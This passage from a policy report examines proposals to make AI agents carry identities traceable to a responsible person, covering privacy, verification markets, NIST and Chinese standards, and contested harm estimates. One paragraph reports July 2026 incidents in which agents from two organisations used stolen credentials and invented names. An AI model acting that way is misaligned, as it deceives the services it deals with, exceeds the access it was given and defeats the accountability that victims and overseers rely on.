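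Large intermediaries are hardest to avoid when identifying the person who delegates to the agent. Ramil and colleagues keep people's existing identifiers, such as an OAuth login or a simple DID. With an OAuth login, some company's login service authenticates the logistics firm's manager, while with a simple DID the delegation chain ends at a key with no name attached. A court needs a legal person to hold responsible, and so far a state register, a bank or some similar institution has to supply that person's name.

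### Would the operators who cause harm enroll?

The most common objection to requiring agents to carry an identity is that criminals won't register theirs. Supporters reply that services can refuse unidentified agents, so unregistered criminals would lose access to the services they want to attack.

That reply works only if a service can recognize an agent, but an agent that fills in the supplier's order form through an ordinary browser can look like a human customer. To exclude such agents reliably, the supplier might have to demand proof of identity from every visitor, including people who have never used an agent.

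Criminals can also enroll under someone else's name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predicts a black market in verified people, as has happened with other real-name systems. Because China's system verifies each person only once, someone who took a small payment for a single face scan could have hundreds of agents registered in their name. A trace would correctly lead to that person, who might have no money and know little about the agents. Investigators would at least have someone to question, which they might not have with an unsigned request.

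Registration might not have helped in the July 2026 incidents either, even though OpenAI and the AI Security Institute are the kind of operators that would comply. Their agents used stolen credentials and invented names, so a useful rule would also have to cover how operators control outgoing requests.

### What an identity gives away

Mandatory identity could let every shop and platform learn who an agent works for. The usual answer is *selective disclosure*, in which the agent reveals only some of the facts in its credential. The logistics agent could show that its operator is a registered company in a certain country without naming the company.

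This hides the principal's name but not necessarily the agent's pattern of behavior. In the Chinese system, an agent has the same public identifier everywhere, so a paper supplier, a bank and a travel site could combine their records of it. The agent's activity may then reveal its principal, as in the paper's example of an agent that books one household's appointments. Using a different identifier for each service would make the records harder to combine, but it would also prevent services from warning each other about a bad agent by its identifier.

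The issuer of a credential may also be able to track its use. In the formats planned for the EU's digital identity wallet, the issuer's signature is identical each time someone presents the same credential. If a shop showed that signature to the issuer, the issuer could recognize it and link the purchase to the user. EU law prohibits this tracking without the user's permission, but the paper argues that the technology doesn't prevent it.

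Hiding names also has drawbacks for victims and honest services. A supplier that can't learn who the bookbinder is can't sue without the authorities' help. It can't ban the bookbinder either, because the bookbinder's next agent would have a new identifier. If model vendors searched their logs for a marker, agents wouldn't need public identities, but the vendors would have to search innocent customers' text.

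An older objection applies to any system that lets the state recover hidden identities. Abelson and colleagues, a group of security researchers, argued in 1997 and again in 2015 that special access for governments creates an attractive target for attackers, makes systems more complex and sets a precedent for other countries. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* replies that splitting the data removes the single target and adds relatively little complexity, but it has no technical answer to the objection about precedent.

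### Who decides which identities count

Critics also worry that verification will favor large intermediaries. Open key directories partly address this, because anyone with a website can publish a key without a platform's approval, but nobody has to accept that key. If most shops leave the decision to the same few verification companies, those companies can shut out an operator whose signatures are valid. They can also influence the standard, as when Singh advised agents to keep sending an older header because one major verifier accepted only that one.

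Services could limit this power by asking only for the identity information they need. A supplier has little reason to care who owns an agent that pays in advance. But if it ships $160,000 of paper on credit, it could require a verified company name for that order without requiring one from agents that only look up prices.

### Where official work stands

In the United States, official work is still at the consultation stage. NIST (2026) published its concept paper on February 5 and took comments until April 2. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November 10 conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The session was to cover a planned project to demonstrate how organizations can identify, authenticate and authorize agents.

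The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is more cautious. It comes from NCCoE, the NIST center responsible for the work, and still calls the project "potential" and leaves open whether a demonstration is the best approach. (The page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of "AI".) The center has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. It intends to produce practical guidelines that companies could choose to follow.

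NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols. The initiative doesn't create legal duties either. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of looking at ways to tie the credentials of a consumer's agent to its user.

China has gone further. In May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines for agents, Xinhua reported in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines discuss agent registration platforms and digital identities, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. They also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transportation, media and public security, according to a translation by Sinocism.

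National standards followed on June 26. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that they aim to create a unified identity framework for all AI agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that registration providers verify each agent, give it a unique code and issue credentials that they can suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

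The seven standards are guidance, not requirements. State television (央视新闻) describes them all as "guiding" standards in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) and puts the first batch of codes at more than 2,000. The split-knowledge system is also voluntary. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* states that no current law requires anyone to bind an agent through the system, and that the paper's assessment would have to be redone if a law did.

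In November, China's industry ministry issued a notice on phones and other devices that come with agents installed. 赵 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that the notice calls for risk assessments and encourages app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps. This gives services a say over agents, in line with the voluntary position, but doesn't require agents to identify themselves.

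The EU AI Act requires certain systems to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. An agent could comply without revealing whose it is. None of these measures requires every agent to carry an identity that leads to a responsible party.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over requiring agents to carry an identity depends on how much harm comes from operators who would obey the rule. Suppose agents cause 1,000 serious losses a year, and victims currently can't trace half of them, whether or not the operator is law-abiding. If law-abiding but careless operators cause 800 of the losses, the requirement could help victims trace up to 400 more. If they cause only 80, it could help with at most 40. The burden of registering would be the same for law-abiding operators in both cases.

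Nobody has published a reliable count of these cases, and the known ones are a biased sample. The July 2026 incidents have detailed explanations because two reputable organizations investigated their own agents and published the results. An attack by an operator who stays hidden may never be recorded as an agent's work. Existing liability rules also matter, because a careless operator whom victims can already find through a contract or a payment doesn't need a new identifier.

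People also disagree about whether agents' users have more to fear from companies or from the state. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* makes this the main test for its own design. Hiding users' names from companies but leaving them with the state may be reasonable where companies are the greater threat, but users should control their own credentials where the state is. If courts can't restrain the authority that traces agents, the paper's advice is "do not deploy escrow here". It doesn't judge whether courts in China can do so.

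The answer could differ from one country to the next, which is a problem for agents that trade across borders. According to the paper, countries with strong courts will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, unless the requests go through the legal process of the country receiving them. Countries have no agreement yet to recognize each other's agent identities. If the bookbinder's agent ordered from a supplier in Germany, the supplier could have valid proof that the agent has a verified principal but no practical way to get the principal's name.

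Operating data from China could settle part of the argument. The system's operators have promised to report, as far as government rules allow, how many agents it has registered and how often authorities have traced one. They caution that zero traces could mean either that the system deters misuse or that few people use it.
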